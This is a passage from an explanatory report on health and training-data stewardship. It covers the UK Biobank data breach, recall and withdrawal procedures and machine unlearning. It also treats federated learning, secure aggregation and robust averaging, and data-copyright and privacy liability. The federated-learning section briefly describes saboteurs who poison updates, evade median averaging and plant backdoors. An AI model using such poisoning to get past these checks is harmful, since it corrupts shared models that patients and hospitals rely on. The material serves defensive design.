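The investigation followed a breach of the newer system. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank looked through more than 160 listings and found three that appeared to offer participants' data. One described records for all 500,000 participants. For two of the listings, the institutions said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. They said this person was a postgraduate in one case and a temporary employee in the other.

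UK Biobank traced the data by matching them to what it had supplied to each project. This did not settle the remaining case, in which a screenshot pointed to one hospital's project but the dataset pointed to another's. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. Much of this account comes from the institutions involved, and UK Biobank could not verify it independently.

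The committee found that UK Biobank had approved the institutions and the registered researchers, but that someone else was using their accounts. This casts doubt on a minister's statement to the House of Commons that the download was a legitimate one by an accredited organisation. The statement was described in a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026).

The platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers export their results, and nobody checked whether those results contained individual participants' records. UK Biobank believes the people involved altered the data before exporting them. Checking every export by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so UK Biobank is developing an automated check for early 2027. Its existing methods for detecting leaked data missed all the listings, and an independent expert concluded that UK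 Biobank might never have known about them without the anonymous email.

Other leaks were accidental. Researchers often publish their code on sites such as GitHub, and some included participants' data by mistake. In the Lords debate, one member quoted an associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute who counted 198 known exposures since the previous summer. UK Biobank says it knows of no participant who has been identified without their cooperation. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher, told the Science Media Centre that two facts about a participant can be enough to find the right record, as the *Guardian* had demonstrated with a participant's cooperation. But an acquaintance or employer might know the same facts. Rocher also pointed out that no deletion audit can reach data already online.

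Controlled access made the response much faster. On 23 April UK Biobank closed the platform and emailed 28,582 researchers, whereas LAION could only post a notice on its website and hope that people with copies would read it. Researchers reported missing conference and thesis deadlines because of the closure. In mid-November UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval to reopen, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a 16 December session on the staged reopening.

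| | Open download | Download under contract | Steward's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the steward can contact | Only people who have made themselves known | The institutions that signed | Every registered user |
| How it removes a record | From its own version only | By asking institutions to delete it | By removing it from every project |
| What escapes its control | Every copy | Backups, shared copies and leaks | Anything a user manages to export |

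Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the UK Biobank case to argue that oversight should continue after a steward grants access, in proportion to the risk. The table supports this, because most of what can go wrong under a contract or on a platform happens after the steward approves the user.

### When a patient or contributor withdraws

People may withdraw their data even when the data contain no errors. By 22 May 2026, 276 UK Biobank participants had asked to withdraw after the breach, and 158 of them had confirmed the request. Those 158 are about one in 2,700 of the people UK Biobank could contact, but each of them is entitled to an effective response.

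The simplest response is to leave the person out of the next version. This keeps the record from future users but does nothing about existing copies. The steward must also be able to find the record, which would be very hard at MAGIC, the European stroke repository, because it keeps no key to its patient codes.

A notice to registered users can correct existing copies only if the users act on it. A platform that controls access to the data can require the correction. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* describes a procedure, begun on 1 April 2026, that gives researchers at least two weeks' notice. On the set day, they lose access to the shared files and the database that include the withdrawn participant, and regain it only by completing an update that removes that participant's data.

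Neither step changes a trained model. The committee at UK Biobank warned of a reasonable prospect that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. Retraining without the withdrawn records is the most thorough remedy. In the notation used earlier for training, if L(θ) is the sum over all records and L_w(θ) is the withdrawn records' part of it, the developer looks for new weights that minimise

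L(θ) − L_w(θ)

A developer can remove records from its copy of the pool and train a new model from scratch. The new model learns nothing directly from those records, but the developer has to pay for a complete training run, and users may keep the old model.

A developer can reduce the amount of retraining by splitting the data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. One withdrawal then requires retraining only one model. This advantage disappears when many people withdraw. If 158 people spread randomly across the parts withdrew, the chance that a given part contained none of them would be 0.95¹⁵⁸, or about 0.03%, so the developer would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. Each model also learns from less data, which may make it worse.

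Machine unlearning is an attempt to reach a similar result from the existing weights. In a common approach, the developer trains the model further to make the withdrawn records less probable, while also training on other records to preserve the model's abilities. This takes much less computation than starting again, but it is hard to tell whether it has worked. A model may stop reproducing a record for one prompt and still reproduce it for another. Comparing the result with a retrained model would require the training run that the developer wanted to avoid, and outside tests of what a model was trained on are unreliable, as Zhang and colleagues argued. Until there is better evidence, a steward should describe unlearning to patients as a way to reduce the risk, not as deletion.

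### The parts of a working recall

To prepare for a recall, every release should have its own version number and a fixed list of records, so that people can compare their copies with the corrected version. Derived datasets and models should state which version they used. Derived datasets and models should also keep each record's original identifier, since a comparison like LAION's is impossible without it. Record-level tracking of the kind Xue built makes this easier.

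The steward also needs a register of who received which version. LAION began to collect this information with Re-LAION-5B, which people can download only after giving their affiliation and agreeing to use it for research. Its Apache 2.0 licence still lets them pass copies on, so the register will miss some holders. UK Biobank went further in its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, which required researchers to list all their public code accounts by 30 April 2026 so the steward knows where to look for accidental leaks.

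The notice should identify the affected versions, explain the fault and give instructions for handling derived datasets and trained models. It should go to the institution as well as the researcher, who may have left. The steward can ask developers to report which models they trained on the data, but normally only a court or regulator could force them to delete a model.

How long users have to delete data should depend on the harm. LAION pointed out in its December 2023 notice that European data protection law requires the immediate deletion of abuse images, while two weeks is reasonable for an ordinary withdrawal. A deadline also needs a penalty. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced that UK Biobank would restore access only to researchers and institutions that had met their obligations, including deleting data from finished projects. This gives them a strong incentive to comply because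 they want to keep using the platform. LAION cannot put the same pressure on a developer who already has everything it published.

The hardest part is proving deletion. UK Biobank's *Confirming data destruction in AMS* requires the lead researcher to check everywhere the data might be, including laptops, email attachments, cloud storage and backups, and to state how the institution deleted each copy. The researcher must not sign while any copy remains. This is far better evidence than an email saying "done", but it still relies on the institution's own statement.

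UK Biobank will therefore pay the accounting firm KPMG and the standards body BSI to collect and review evidence of deletion from about 1,000 institutions, according to its *Data deletion Inspections* (2026). A smaller random check would be cheaper and would show whether false declarations were common, but it would miss most of them. If 35 of 700 institutions had wrongly confirmed deletion, inspecting 70 at random would have about a 97% chance of catching at least one, but would on average find only three or four. To look for all of them, a steward has to check every institution, and even then an inspector can't rule out a copy that nobody at the institution remembers.

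## Does it help to leave the data with each institution?

Leaving the data with each institution helps control who holds them, but makes them harder to check. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without sending their records to anyone. Each hospital can stop taking part at any time, and there are no outside copies of its records to recall. But the steward can't look at the records, so it has trouble finding a faulty contribution, and some methods that protect patients' privacy make this harder.

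### One round of training

The steward of a federation runs a central server and holds a model instead of a dataset. A round of training has four steps:

1. The server sends the model's current weights to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records, often for a single pass through them.
3. Each hospital sends back its new weights, or just the change from the old ones. This change is the hospital's update.
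4. The server averages what it receives and starts the next round with the result.

The usual average gives more influence to hospitals with more data. If hospital i has mᵢ of the federation's m records and returns the weights θᵢ, then

new θ = Σ (mᵢ / m) × θᵢ

Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Federated learning in medicine*, simulated leaving the data with each institution, using the scans of 210 brain tumour patients grouped by the ten institutions that had supplied them. The federated models reached 99% of the quality of models trained on the pooled scans, although training them took 2.26 times as many passes through the data.

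With federation, nobody outside the hospital downloads the records, which avoids the problem UK Biobank had when hundreds of institutions did not confirm they had deleted their downloads. The hospital can also keep the link between a training record and the patient's file, so its staff can look up an implausible value. If a patient withdraws, the hospital removes the record before the next training round, but the model's weights still contain what it learned from that record in earlier rounds.

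### The brain tumour study

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes what was then the largest federation in medicine. Its model outlines glioblastoma, a rare and aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. The team started with a model trained on 231 public cases from 16 sites and added 55 more sites, for a total of 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. They held back six sites to test the model on unfamiliar hospitals and trained it on the remaining 5,724 patients.

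Each outline's score was its overlap with the experts' outline, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The paper's abstract reports that the final model was 33% better than the public one at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target, and 23% better for the complete tumour. The results section gives the same figure for the surgical part but 16% for the complete tumour. At the six sites left out of training, the gains were 27% for the surgical part and 16% for the complete tumour.

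These gains show the value of more data, but nobody trained a pooled model on the same patients, so they don't show whether federation itself helped. More data also eventually stopped helping. An earlier model, trained on 2,471 patients from 35 sites, did about as well as the final one on unfamiliar scans.

Some sites had faulty data. During training, the team monitored the model's average score across all sites, so they could correct only faults large enough to lower that average noticeably. They found subtler faults after training, by looking for sites with unusually low scores. One was Site 48, where some of the expert outlines were wrong. It had only 46 of the 5,493 patients at the 49 sites that joined the training. Suppose the model scored 0.8 everywhere else and 0.4 at Site 48. The average would then fall by only

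(46 / 5,493) × 0.4 ≈ 0.003

Pati and colleagues think Site 48 was too small to do much harm, but they do not know how much better the model would have been without the site's errors. Unusual patients can also produce a low score, so the cause can't be identified from the score alone. Site 48 had shared a small sample of its data, which contained similar errors, so diagnosing the fault relied on some data leaving the hospital.

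The team had given every site the same preparation software, a written protocol with examples of common mistakes, and live training sessions, but had no automatic check on the quality of the data each site then used. They recommend software that alerts a hospital when its local score is unusually low. A steward should make such checks compulsory, since INCISIVE's hospitals could skip their checks and some patient details were left in the data.

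### Testing models at 32 institutions

Hospitals can also keep their data and use it to test other people's models. In the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, Zenk, Baid and colleagues sent 41 models to 32 institutions that held 2,625 test cases in total (*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, 2025). The developers had trained the models conventionally, on pooled data.

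The top-ranked model's median overlap score was above 0.9 at most institutions but lower at some, and the model failed on individual patients even at institutions that had supplied training data. A test at a few hospitals could easily have missed these problems. But the organisers had little information about each patient or scanner, which limited how well they could explain the failures.

Setting up the software for the test took several weeks, and the organisers fixed problems remotely through log files, emails and video calls. Five institutions still couldn't run every model. Computing time was a smaller obstacle, since one graphics processor could run all 41 models on 100 patients in 86 hours.

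After the challenge, the organisers were able to inspect 1,201 cases from 16 institutions. They found major errors in the expert outlines or scans of 125 cases (10.4%), including empty outlines and duplicate scans. They could not inspect the remaining test cases, which made up more than half of the total. If the error rate was the same in those cases, about 150 more had major errors.

Zenk and colleagues also found a way to narrow the search. They ranked the cases by how well the expert's outline agreed with a leading model's, and the lowest fifth contained 54.4% of the errors. A hospital could do this on its own computers. If its staff checked only that fifth, they would find errors 2.7 times as fast as by checking at random, but would miss almost half of them. The models' training data also contains some of the same mistakes, such as blood labelled as active tumour, so a model may agree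 with a wrong outline.

In their commentary *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (2026), Peltonen and Chomutare argue that coordination is the main difficulty of federation. They spent three years building a network of nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. Firewall settings alone took weeks, and agreeing on a code of conduct and a common model took months. Each site needed people who could run and debug the software, and who owns a jointly trained model remains unresolved. They still favour federation, but propose that less well-equipped institutions take on smaller roles with help from the others. Without such help, a federation could shut out the same rural and poorer hospitals that struggled to join N3C.

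### Hiding each hospital's update

An update can reveal something about the patients whose data produced it, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training records from it. Secure aggregation protects patients by letting the steward see only the sum of all updates.

One version uses two servers whose operators promise not to compare what they receive. A hospital whose update is 1.1 picks a random number, say 7.4, and sends 7.4 to one server and −6.3 to the other. Neither server can learn anything about the update from its number alone. Each server adds up the numbers from all the hospitals, and adding the two totals gives the sum of the hospitals' updates.

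Real updates contain millions of numbers, but suppose five hospitals each send one: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 25. The sum is 29 and the mean is 5.8. The steward may notice that 5.8 is strange, but cannot tell which hospital sent the 25.

Cryptographers can restore part of the check. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) builds on a method that lets two servers confirm that a hidden update is no larger than a set limit. With a limit of 3, the servers would reject the update of 25 without learning its value. A harmful update within the limit would still pass, and wrong labels like those at Site 48 may well produce updates of ordinary size.

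VeilFL is for groups that also want to hide which members took part in a round. When participation is hidden, five rejected updates could be five members' honest mistakes or one member's repeated misconduct. VeilFL lets one committee link confirmed faults to the same unknown member. A second committee can help reveal that member's identity only after an agreed number of linked faults, so nobody loses their anonymity over one accident. The scheme assumes that its two servers follow the rules and do not collude.

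A dishonest server could also make a false accusation. *TAPAS* (2026) points out that in some private aggregation systems, a server that detects an inconsistency has to stop but cannot prove who caused it. The paper proposes having participants sign their messages, so that an accusation requires evidence.

A steward can also hide the updates but require each hospital to report how well the shared model scores on its own patients. Scores for individual sites exposed Site 48. A saboteur could report a false score, but an honest hospital with bad labels would have no reason to.

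### Averages that resist a saboteur

If the steward can see the individual updates, it can use robust averaging, which limits the influence of extreme values. The simplest form replaces the mean with the median, as *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proposed. Engineers call participants "Byzantine" if they may send anything. The median of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 25 is 1.0, so the saboteur's 25 has no effect on the result.

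Now suppose the fifth hospital is honest but has unusual patients, and its update is 3.0. The mean is 1.4, but the median is still 1.0, so those patients have almost no effect on the model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes this conflict between robustness and fairness.

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured this on real medical data divided by hospital or region. The table compares the ordinary mean with the median when all participants are honest and have equal weight. An influence of 1 means an equal share. Each dataset has its own scoring measure.

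| Data | Least influential participant under the median | Its influence | Average score, mean to median | Lowest participant's score, mean to median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Switzerland, with 30 training patients | 0.49 | 70.9 to 72.8 | 66.6 to 69.8 |
| Breast cancer, 6 regions | The southern region | 0.64 | 82.0 to 79.2 | 64.3 to 65.6 |
| Skin lesions, 6 centres | The largest centre, with 53.4% of the images | 0.48 | 49.6 to 44.3 | 43.8 to 37.1 |

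Using the median reduced the influence of the most unusual participant, which was not always the smallest. This did not lower scores on the heart data, but it did on the skin data, where the unusual centre had most of the images.

Giving larger centres more weight creates a different problem, because a centre with more than half the weight always determines the weighted median. One centre in the skin data had that much weight, so the other five gained almost nothing from taking part. When that centre turned malicious, its attack lowered performance by 25.1 points beyond the loss of its honest data, compared with 3.8 points under the unweighted median.

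A saboteur can also evade robust averaging, which assumes that harmful updates are outliers (*Fairis*, 2026). In one of Malkani's tests on the heart data, updates were combined by taking their median, and an attacker who stayed within the normal spread of updates still lowered the worst-served honest hospital's score by 9.5 points. The steward also cannot search the hospitals' records for planted examples, and a few hundred of those were enough to create some backdoors.

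Clipping shrinks extreme updates instead of discarding them. If the reference value is 1.0 and no update may differ from it by more than 2, the saboteur's 25 becomes 3.0, while the unusual hospital's 3.0 stays the same. The mean is 1.4 in either case, so the honest hospital keeps its full influence and the saboteur has no more influence than that hospital.

In Malkani's tests with honest participants, unweighted clipping scored within 0.2 points of the ordinary mean on the skin and breast cancer data, and 2.5 points higher on the heart data. When the largest participant attacked, the attack lowered clipping's score by at most 2.9 points on the heart and skin data, but by 8.7 on the breast cancer data. The tests used small federations and simple models, but clipping looks like a better default than the median for a few hospitals.

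The steward needs some data of its own to distinguish an unusual hospital from a saboteur. *FUSE* (2026) describes a screening method for a type of training that deliberately enlarges the updates of participants for whom the model performs poorly. An update's size can't identify an attacker in this type of training, so the server compares updates with a small trusted set of labelled examples. A federation that uses this method therefore still has to pool a little data.

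### Bringing users to the data

In a secure research environment, such as UK Biobank's platform, approved researchers analyse the records where the steward keeps them. The steward should check their results before anything leaves the environment, but nobody did this at UK Biobank before the breach.

| | Federated learning | Secure research environment |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | Each hospital | The steward |
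| Who can compare records across hospitals | Nobody | The steward and approved researchers |
| What happens when a patient withdraws | The hospital leaves the record out of future rounds | The steward removes the record from every project |
| What one break-in can expose | One hospital's records, or the updates | Potentially the whole pool |
| What leaves | Updates and the trained model | Approved results, which may include a model |

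Federation avoids creating copies of the data outside the hospitals, but it leaves each hospital to check its own records, which requires staff. It also makes faults harder to find and explain, especially those that appear only when someone compares hospitals. Hospitals that can lawfully pool their data in a well-run secure environment should usually do that instead, because someone can then investigate a fault by looking at the records.

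Where law or mistrust rules that out, a federation can recover some of the lost oversight by placing a small sample of cases in a secure environment. In the brain tumour study, 14 random cases from each of the 49 training sites would have made 686 cases, about an eighth of the total. If a fifth of a site's outlines were wrong, an inspector would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one error in that site's sample.

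The hospitals should also agree on rules before training starts. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* suggests deciding how to handle requests to remove data, and *Federated learning in cancer imaging* recommends keeping training logs and making clear who is responsible for approving updates. In the network described in *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, an algorithm needs approval by consensus before it can run at any site. Then a patient or regulator at least knows whom to ask about a fault, even if only the hospital can look at the record.

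## Who is liable when pooled data cause harm?

The downstream developer is usually the easiest party to hold liable, because it put the product on the market and is the most likely to have money. Stewards are most at risk of liability when they copied protected work themselves or decided how to use personal data. Contributors rarely pay unless they broke a promise or a privacy law. Liability also varies by country, and this section describes the law of the European Union and the United States in early December 2026, with Germany as the main example of national law.

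### What the contracts promise

Users of the open pools get no warranty or indemnity. A warranty is a binding promise that something is true, for example, that a contributor had permission to share its data. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses if someone sues.

Google DeepMind releases Open X-Embodiment's software under the Apache 2.0 licence and its other materials under a Creative Commons attribution licence, all "as is". The Cancer Imaging Archive distributes RICORD, RSNA's COVID-19 collection, under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. Both Creative Commons licences disclaim any warranty of title, accuracy or freedom from hidden defects, and neither licenses privacy rights. RICORD's licence therefore gives developers no promise that patients agreed to the use of their data.

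LAION releases Re-LAION-5B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which makes users solely responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate. The licence excludes liability for damages except where the law requires it, for instance after gross negligence. Its indemnity protects LAION. A company that passes on the dataset with its own warranty must cover any claims against LAION that result from that warranty.

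Some contributors make promises about their data that users of the pooled dataset normally can't enforce. A robotics laboratory confirms that its institution agreed and that it followed the law, and a hospital signs a submission agreement. If the laboratory's confirmation was false, Google DeepMind might have a claim against it, but a developer who never dealt with the laboratory normally would not. Web authors sign no agreement and make no promises about their data.

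None of these terms binds a photographer, a patient or someone injured by a robot, because a contract binds only the people who accepted it. An "as is" clause may stop the developer from recovering its losses from the steward, but it doesn't affect the injured person's claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also forbids manufacturers to limit their liability to injured people by contract. Under Article 26 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, institutions that divide their duties among themselves must still answer individually to each person whose data they use. An indemnity can change who pays in the end, but only as far as the party that gave it has the assets to pay.

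### What a claimant has to prove

| Harm | Against a contributor | Against the steward | Against the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringed copyright | It supplied the work without permission | It copied or published the work, and no exception applies | It copied the work for training, or its model reproduces the work, and no exception applies |
| Exposed personal data (EU) | It helped decide how to use the data, broke the GDPR and caused damage | The same | The same, including for data that its model reveals |
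| Illegal images | It knowingly supplied them | It knowingly held or distributed them | It knowingly held or distributed them |
| Injury by a product (EU) | It was careless, and this caused the injury | It was careless, or the dataset was a defective component | The product was defective and caused the injury |

Causation is the hardest of these to prove against a contributor. Training combines every sub-dataset in one set of weights, so the problem of many hands makes it hard to show whose data caused the harm. Copyright claims avoid this difficulty because making the copy can be unlawful whatever the model later does.

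### Copyright: the case against LAION

*Kneschke v. LAION* tests whether a steward may copy pictures to build a pool. According to an English version of the court's press release in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), LAION took image addresses from a US dataset in the second half of 2021, downloaded the pictures and used software to check whether each one matched its description. It then published the addresses and descriptions of the pictures that matched. LAION had downloaded a preview of one of Robert Kneschke's photographs from the website of a stock photo agency, which prohibited access by bots. Kneschke sued for an injunction, a court order to stop the copying.

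German copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis to obtain information. Section 44b lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form. Section 60d covers non-commercial research bodies and has no opt-out.

The regional court in Hamburg dismissed the case in September 2024 under the research exception and left the general one open. The appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 and held that both applied, as Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), its press release, explains. It reasoned in four steps:

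1. Downloading the preview was copying, and LAION had no permission.
2. Checking whether a description fits a picture is itself an analysis to obtain information. It therefore didn't matter whether training a model would also count as mining.
3. The agency's ban counted as Kneschke's own opt-out, but he had not shown that a ban in ordinary language was machine-readable in 2021.
4. LAION was doing research. Companies could use the dataset, but none had a decisive influence over LAION.

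The third step may not protect a steward who copies the same page today, since language models can now read such a ban easily.

Kneschke argued in the first court that data mining should uncover hidden information, not exploit creative content to make competing products. He also cited LAION's disclaimer about the dataset, according to the judgment published by Dalloz Actualité (2024). In the second step of its reasoning, the appeal court avoided the main argument by treating building a dataset separately from training on it.

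Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining requires large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining. The presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy and said the court must refer open questions of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice, according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Six days later, Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the court as poised to make such a referral. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the German court's decision.

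Even a final victory for LAION might not protect the developers who use its dataset. In a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that section 44b covers copying to assemble training data but not copying during training itself. It also held the operator liable for infringing outputs when users enter simple prompts. The headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, list an appeal against the ruling.

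Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, took a different view in November 2026. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, he concluded that the EU's mining exception usually covers training, but not on plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites. He considered the questions about training inadmissible and answered them only for completeness (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). The Court of Justice often follows such opinions but doesn't have to. If it agrees with the Munich court instead, a steward could lawfully list a photograph that a developer may not train on.

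### A $1.5 billion settlement over the source of the books

The largest copyright settlement over AI training also depended on where the copies came from. In June 2025 a US judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses, but that downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026).

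Anthropic's settlement pays roughly $3,100 for each of about 482,000 books, before lawyers' fees. US courts can award between $750 and $30,000 per infringed work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. At the maximum, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion, so it had good reason to settle. It paid for its own decision to download the books, while the people who ran the pirate libraries paid nothing.

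The class of claimants covered books from two pirate libraries. Alsup had declined to include the books in Books3, the mislabelled pirate collection, partly because its records made the works harder to identify. Poor provenance records made it harder for authors to bring a joint claim, which gives a careless steward or developer an incentive to keep poor records.

Disclosure laws partly correct this. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. inno3's *Open Source and AI* points out that the duties apply even to openly released models.

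California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish similar information since 1 January 2026, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Neither law entitles an author to damages or requires a list of every work, but if a summary names a pool, the author knows where to look. AB 2013 covers systems that generate content such as text or images, so it does not apply to an ordinary X-ray classifier.

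### Personal data: liable for the entire damage

European privacy law is the greatest legal risk for institutions that run a pool together. Under the GDPR, a controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Article 82 lets anyone who suffers damage from an infringement claim compensation, including for distress and other non-financial harm. The EU's Court of Justice requires the claimant to prove an infringement, damage and a causal link, but the damage need not be serious. A controller avoids liability only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

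Individual awards can be small. In a 2024 ruling on data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data is itself damage and considered about €100 suitable compensation. At that rate, damages for the 168,000 job applications that Hong and colleagues estimated are in CommonPool would total about €16.8 million, although the GDPR would not cover all of the applicants.

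Institutions that decide together why and how to use data are joint controllers. According to Thomas Helbing's *Joint Controllers (Article 26 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, they need not have equal influence, and none of them needs access to the data. A hospital in a federation could therefore be a joint controller for training that uses records it has never seen.

The EU's Court of Justice limited joint responsibility in its 2019 *Fashion ID* judgment. A shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. By the same reasoning, a hospital that lawfully sends scans to a pool would not be responsible for a leak at a university that downloaded them, unless the hospital had helped decide how the university would use them.

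American patients are in a much weaker position. They can't sue under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and their other claims often fail because they can't show harm. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, a patient sued the University of Chicago, which now holds the MIDRC contract, for giving Google de-identified records to develop predictive software. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2023 because he had not plausibly alleged that anyone had identified him or that he had suffered a concrete injury.

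### Illegal images: what did they know?

Liability for child sexual abuse images depends mainly on what the defendant knew. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess or distribute them, and lets victims sue for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. A steward who knew that a web-scale collection might contain such images did not necessarily know that it held any particular one. LAION published links rather than images, which claimants would also have to address.

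A recall notice makes it harder for anyone who reads it to plead ignorance. Before December 2023, a developer with a copy of LAION-5B could plausibly say it didn't know about the illegal images, but that defence is much weaker for a developer that kept an unfiltered copy after LAION's warning. This gives developers a reason to act on recalls, but it could also tempt them not to read the notices. Courts can counter that by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as US criminal courts already do.

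Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned the sale and use of certain AI systems that generate such images. The amended AI Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems built for that purpose, as well as any system that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design or training makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies to whoever sells or uses the system, so the steward of its training data is not directly liable. But the fines give developers a strong financial reason to ask what a pool contains.

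### Injury by a product

The EU's Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so it covers a robot's control model and a program that reads X-rays. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely.

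Suppose a robot arm strikes a worker because it has learned to follow the camera angle instead of the instruction. The worker doesn't need to find out which laboratory's recordings taught the arm to do this. The manufacturer could argue that nobody could have discovered the fault with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive allows this defence unless a country has opted out of the defence. The argument would be hard to make for shortcuts, because researchers have published tests for them since at least 2018.

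The worker might also have a claim against the steward if the training dataset counts as a component, because the maker of a defective component is liable too. The directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that someone integrates into or connects with a product. There are two good arguments that a training dataset doesn't qualify. The directive's introductory text excludes information as such, giving e-books and media files as examples, and the developer uses a dataset to make the model but doesn't normally build it into the finished product. A live data service, however, can be a component, and the directive gives the example of continuously supplying traffic data to a navigation system.

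The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of information under the previous directive. In 2021 it ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A court could treat a dataset differently because a machine processes it without assessing whether it is correct, but a fixed collection of recordings is probably not a component.

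US law is less favourable to stewards, because courts have treated some published information as a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. Robot recordings resemble charts more than books. But product liability applies to commercial sellers, which excludes a university that gives data away.

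That leaves negligence, which requires proof that the steward or contributor owed the injured person a duty of care, broke it and caused the injury. In Europe, national law governs such claims, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on fault-based liability for AI. The strongest claim would be against a steward who knew of a specific fault and kept distributing the data without a warning.

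The AI Act's data rules could later help claimants. Article 10 requires the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that type of harm. But the high-risk rules have been postponed. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety laws. These products include medical devices, according to National Law Review.

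Article 10 may not apply to robots at all. The amendment moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the AI Act's articles apply, and the Commission must write separate safety rules for them. Until it does, claimants have no specific data quality standard to cite.

Developers also can't rely on stewards for information. Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the maker needs. The rule exempts anyone who offers tools or components, other than general-purpose models, to the public under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page says such suppliers should be encouraged to publish data sheets, but this is not a duty. The Act doesn't specify whether a dataset counts as a component here, and a pool with a non-commercial licence might not qualify as open source. A company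 that builds a medical device on an open pool therefore has the full duty of data quality but may have no right to information from the steward.

### Orders to delete or stop training a model

A developer can lose its model because of one contributor's data. Everalbum, a photo storage company, combined its users' photos with public datasets to train face recognition. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required it to delete the models it had developed "in whole or in part" with those photos. The order made no exception for models also trained on the public datasets.

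The European Data Protection Board stated in December 2024 that a data protection authority may order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or, if that is not enough and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. Such an order binds only the developer it names, so if 200 companies had trained on the same faulty pool, the authorities would have to act against each of them.

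Copyright courts have so far been more inclined to stop the copying than to make developers delete their models. Anthropic had to destroy pirated files but could keep its models. In July 2026, the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) ordered the developer of a music generator to stop copying specified songs for training, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order covers training in the United States, so the developer could not avoid it by moving its computers there.

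A deletion order can cost a developer far more than compensation would. Even if the fault came from only one of 60 sub-datasets, the developer has to retrain the whole model, and the "as is" clause will probably prevent it from recovering the cost from the steward.

### When one institution pays for five

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, controllers involved in the same processing are jointly and severally liable, which means each is liable for the entire damage if it is responsible for any of it. Suppose five institutions run a health data pool together and expose patients' records, causing €500,000 of damage. Institution A is 60% at fault, and B, C, D and E are 10% each. If the patients sue only B, B must pay the full €500,000.

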